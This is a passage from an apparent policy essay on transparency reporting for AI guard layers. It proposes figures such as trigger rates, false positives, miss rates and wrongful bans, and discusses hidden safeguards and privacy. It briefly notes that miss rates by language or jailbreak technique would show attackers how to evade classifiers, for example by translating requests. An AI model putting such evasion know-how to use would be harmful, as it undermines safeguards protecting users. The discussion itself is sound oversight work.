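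Anthropic kept the safeguard secret because a hidden safeguard can be narrower. That reason had some merit, and making the safeguard visible may have meant interrupting more people. But those people can rephrase, complain or use another model. Someone who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build further work on it, and in research a wrong result that looks normal is usually worse than no result.

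A company could compromise by disclosing that a hidden safeguard exists, what subject it covers and how often it triggers, without notifying each user. Researchers could then avoid relying on the model in that area. Users still couldn't challenge a mistake, so the company would have to check a sample of the affected answers itself and publish the error rate.

### What a guard-layer report should contain

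A useful report could be short. Five kinds of figures would answer most of the questions that ban counts leave open.

| Figure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Triggers per 100,000 requests, by rule and by action taken | Count them in the logs |
| Share of triggers caused by harmless requests, with deliberate blocks listed separately | Have people label a random sample of triggers |
| False-positive rates for particular languages and professions | Test harmless requests written by people from those groups |
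| Share of harmful requests missed | Sample traffic for common harms and pay testers to attack the system for rare ones |
| Share of bans that were wrong, by reason for the ban | Have people recheck a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed |

Companies should report each figure with the sample size and the version of the classifier. They should also count both requests and sessions, and list fallbacks separately from refusals.

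Most of this is practical. If Anthropic had reviewers recheck 1,000 random bans from the first half of 2026, at ten minutes each, the work would take about 167 hours. If they found 20 mistakes, the true error rate would probably lie between about 1.3% and 3.1%, a far narrower range than the 0.37% to 10.6% that the appeal figures allow. The reviewers shouldn't know whether the user appealed or what the first reviewer decided. Meta already publishes a similar figure, the overall precision of its enforcement.

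Labelling samples of conversations raises a privacy problem because someone has to read them. A company could limit this problem by using small samples, removing names and excluding customers whose contracts forbid human review. It would then have to state which customers it left out, since their traffic may differ from everyone else's.

Companies have good reason to withhold some figures on misses. If a company published that its classifier caught 90% of dangerous requests in English and 40% in another language, attackers would know which language to translate their requests into. A table of miss rates by jailbreak technique would help them even more. Companies can still publish a combined miss rate for each broad kind of harm, give the details to an auditor, and release older results once they have fixed the weaknesses.

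False-positive rates rarely need the same secrecy. An attacker learns little from aggregate figures, such as that 2% of bans were wrong or that nurses get blocked twice as often as teachers. A detailed list of harmless requests that the system only just allows might help someone find its boundary.

Companies could still abuse the security argument to hide figures that are merely embarrassing. The DSA's rules for audit and risk reports offer a reasonable check. A company may remove information from the public version if, for example, publishing it would undermine public security or harm users. But the European Commission says such redactions must be exceptional, and the company must justify each one to the Commission and the national regulator. Under similar rules for guard layers, a company could leave the language its guard handles worst out of the public report, but it would have to convince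 a regulator that disclosing this weakness would be a security risk.
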